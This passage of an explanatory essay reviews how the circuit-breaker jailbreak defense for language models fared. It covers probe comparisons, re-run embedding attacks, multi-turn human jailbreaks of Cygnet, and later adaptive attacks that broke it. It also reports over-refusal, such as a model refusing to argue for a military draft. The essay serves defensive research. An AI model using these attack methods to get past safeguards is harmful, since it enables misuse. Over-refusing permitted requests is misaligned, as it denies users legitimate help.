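One of the paper's coauthors, apparently Dan Hendrycks, replied in the comments. The commenter mentions two earlier papers of their own, and both are by Hendrycks. The coauthor said that nobody had claimed jailbreaks were "solved once and for all", but that attacks were "genuinely harder now". According to the coauthor, the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying, and people known for jailbreaking had found the model very hard to break.

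The coauthor was also puzzled that Roger gave a 20% chance that nobody would find a jailbreak within three months. The coauthor wrote that holding out for more than a day would already be a tremendous advance. A commenter under the post by mikes said that someone jailbroke Cygnet in three hours, which, if true, is well short of a day.

"Harder" is a much more modest claim than the paper's "attack-agnostic", and easier to reconcile with what Confirm Labs found. But the coauthor wasn't answering Confirm Labs, since the exchange with Roger was before Gray Swan released the code and mikes posted a few days after the release.

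### Was there an answer to Confirm Labs?

Zou and colleagues seem not to have answered the post directly in public, though they may have discussed its findings somewhere less visible. No one commented under the post as an author of the defense. Zou and colleagues restate their original claims on Gray Swan's website. In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2024, they still call the method attack-agnostic, and neither the main text nor the reference list mentions Confirm Labs.

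Gray Swan made it easier for others to test the defense by releasing the code and models, and Confirm Labs could not have run its tests without them. Gray Swan also ran a public jailbreaking competition, and one of its joint winners later claimed to be among the few people who had got past the company's circuit breakers. The company let outside researchers attack Cygnet too. Zou and colleagues responded to Roger's main objection by running the experiment he had asked for.

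### RR against probes

The coauthor had told Roger that a probe might perform about as well as RR, and that this would be fine because performance mattered more than the method. When the code came out in July, Zou and colleagues added the probe comparison described earlier and thanked Roger for feedback. In that comparison, the probes and RR refused about equally often on WildChat.

They trained the probes on the same harmful and ordinary text as RR. If a probe flagged even one token of an answer, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

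| | Llama-3, linear probe | Llama-3, small neural network | Llama-3 + RR | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, small neural network | Mistral + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Hand-written | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| TAP-T | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Input embedding | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
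| **Average** | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

RR had the lowest average on both models, though on Mistral the small neural network did better against hand-written jailbreaks and the embedding attack. Without any defense, the averages were 32.6% for Llama-3 and 80.6% for Mistral, so even the linear probe achieved 80% of RR's reduction on Llama-3 and 89% on Mistral. The probe doesn't change the model, and a developer can make it stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold.

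Zou and colleagues point out that the probes faced a weaker attacker, who didn't know about them. The probes would probably do worse against an attacker who did. But the attacks on RR weren't aimed at its supposed alarm either, and Roger accepted that his complaint about unequal attacks didn't apply here. The table compares the two defenses against attackers who ignore how they work, so it doesn't show which would hold up better against attacks designed for it.

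Confirm Labs' activation-guided attack came closer to such a test for RR. A later comment under Roger's original post called it a better version of the attack he had suggested and said it worked very well.

### Roger's day of experiments

After the release, Roger spent a day experimenting with the code and reported that he had been mostly wrong. He thought the linear probes were well set up, apart from a small data error that hardly affected the results. He conceded that RR beat "linear probes done quickly and well".

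He had also expected RR to be much weaker against attack text placed before a request than after it. In his embedding tests on 50 requests, however, attacks succeeded 56% of the time with the text before the request and 50% with it after, a difference small enough to be chance.

Both rates were far above the paper's 9.6%. Roger attributed the difference to trusting the automated judge, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked its verdicts by hand. If that is the whole explanation, most of the apparent successes were false, which illustrates the LessWrong critic's warning about jailbreaks that only look successful.

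Roger also tried new harmful requests, and the model handled them better than he had expected from its training data. It usually refused at the start, although the paper's opening illustration shows a model breaking off midway through a harmful answer. This fits the over-refusal results, since a model that reacts to the request itself can also react to a harmless one. In about a dozen prompts, the oddest behavior Roger found was that the model refused to argue for a US military draft but would argue against one.

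Roger expected probes to match RR if they were tuned as much, so he didn't conclude that disrupting activations is inherently better than reading them. He attributed much of RR's performance to its training data, which was larger and better than earlier collections. The paper didn't compare RR with ordinary adversarial training on the same data, which would also have been useful. Roger guessed that such training would do much better than the adversarially trained model in the paper but gave an 80% chance that it would fall short of RR.

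Another commenter wondered whether RR had won because its adapters have many more trainable parameters than a linear probe. Roger had quickly tried a classifier with similar adapters, and it did worse than the linear probe. He suspected that it had fitted the training examples too closely, but he hadn't spent long tuning it. RR did outperform probes in these tests, but the reason remained unclear.

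### The embedding attack, run again

A second critical test appeared in the same month as Confirm Labs' post. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-ran the embedding attack and raised its success rate from 9.6% on the Llama-3 RR model and 15.7% on the Mistral RR model to 100% on both.

Schwinn and Geisler checked answers by hand, so the mistake that inflated Roger's numbers is unlikely to explain their result. They thank the defense's authors for their help. The result confirms what Confirm Labs' prompts had suggested, that the rates in the original paper were low because its search missed inputs that would have worked.

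The undefended models failed just as completely, so RR showed no benefit against this attack at full strength. But a test that every model fails can't show which one is harder to break. RR might still force an attacker to search for longer, which the final success rate wouldn't show.

Schwinn and Geisler also caution, as Zou and colleagues had, that the attack may not be realistic. But Zou and colleagues had also used the attack as evidence about worst-case attackers, and the re-test contradicted that evidence.

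Schwinn and Geisler see this as part of a pattern. Over the previous decade, adversarial training had been one of the few reliable ways to make models more robust, and many alternatives had failed once other researchers tested them rigorously.

### People against Cygnet

Cygnet had the best results in the original paper, but it did far worse against human testers in August 2024. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, researchers at Scale AI asked experienced testers to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including Cygnet and the open RR model. The testers got harmful answers from Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 requests.

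The testers had ordinary access through a chat window. They couldn't see the model's internals or write the start of its answers, and they had at most 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three people tried each request, and a human reviewer and a judge model checked the successes. Gray Swan had given permission, and the Scale AI team thanks Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, among others, for assistance and feedback.

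The human testers succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the open RR model, whereas automated attacks had succeeded more often against the RR model. This could mean that Cygnet's additional defenses do little against a person who adapts to the model's replies. Differences among the testers could also explain part of the result, because the group changed during the project and their skill varied.

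These results don't contradict Zou and colleagues' claim of dramatically better robustness, which covered only conversations with a single message. Across the four defenses, about 92% of the successful conversations took more than one message. But a chatbot's users can always send another message, so the restriction is serious in practice.

The study also gives a rough idea of an attacker's effort, which the LessWrong critic had wanted to know. Successful attacks were quick, taking 13.9 minutes on average against RR and 16.5 against Cygnet. These averages leave out failed attempts, and there is no matching figure for the undefended Llama-3, so they don't show how much time circuit breakers added.

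*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a standard automated attack on Cygnet succeeded on 5% of requests, a much lower rate than for the open RR model. A modified version of the attack succeeded on most requests (the paper gives both 67% and 86%).

### Stronger automated attacks on RR

Confirm Labs had changed the opening by hand for one request. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness with an automated search that was based on the model's whole answers instead of one fixed opening. The attack success rate against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 rose from 2% to 50%.

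The 2% is close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG, so the original measurement seems sound for the attack they used. The same change only roughly doubled success on the undefended Llama-3, a much smaller relative increase. Much of RR's apparent strength against GCG therefore depended on the search's target. This result is better evidence than Confirm Labs' single request because it comes from a standard set of requests and a method that doesn't require a person to make a new guess each time.

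The attack succeeded only 50% of the time and needed the model's weights. This result supports Confirm Labs' word "moderate" fairly well, at least for an attacker who has the weights.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found none of the defenses robust to adaptive attacks, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting scoring errors.

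Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, however hard that was. In their view, a defense isn't secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of GPUs. A company trying to discourage casual misuse could reasonably value a defense that takes a day to break, but it couldn't rely on that defense against a well-funded attacker.

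They also group circuit breakers with defenses trained on existing attacks. This doesn't fit RR very well, since Zou and colleagues designed it to avoid such training, but the difference mattered less than they had hoped because adaptive attacks got past both kinds of defense.

### Later uses

RR has remained useful as a starting point for other defenses. Lu and colleagues, for example, trained a version for multi-turn conversations, which Zou and colleagues had left out. Other researchers have tried using circuit breakers to keep an assistant on set topics, such as questions about one company's product. This requires less robustness than preventing serious misuse, because an occasional off-topic answer does little harm and few users will spend hours trying to get one.

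Zou and colleagues suggest that developers use RR and probes together, as separate layers of defense. They also found that RR visibly changes the activations when it takes effect. A probe could detect that change, and the system could then stop the answer and show the user an explanation. This would at least keep users from seeing the garbled text that RR can produce.

It is less clear how widely developers use RR in products. Gray Swan offered Cygnet through an API, but Cygnet combined circuit breakers with other defenses that the company didn't disclose. Larger developers rarely describe their safeguards in enough detail to show whether Roger's last prediction was right. There is clearer public evidence that developers use separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic, for example, has described using them to protect its models.
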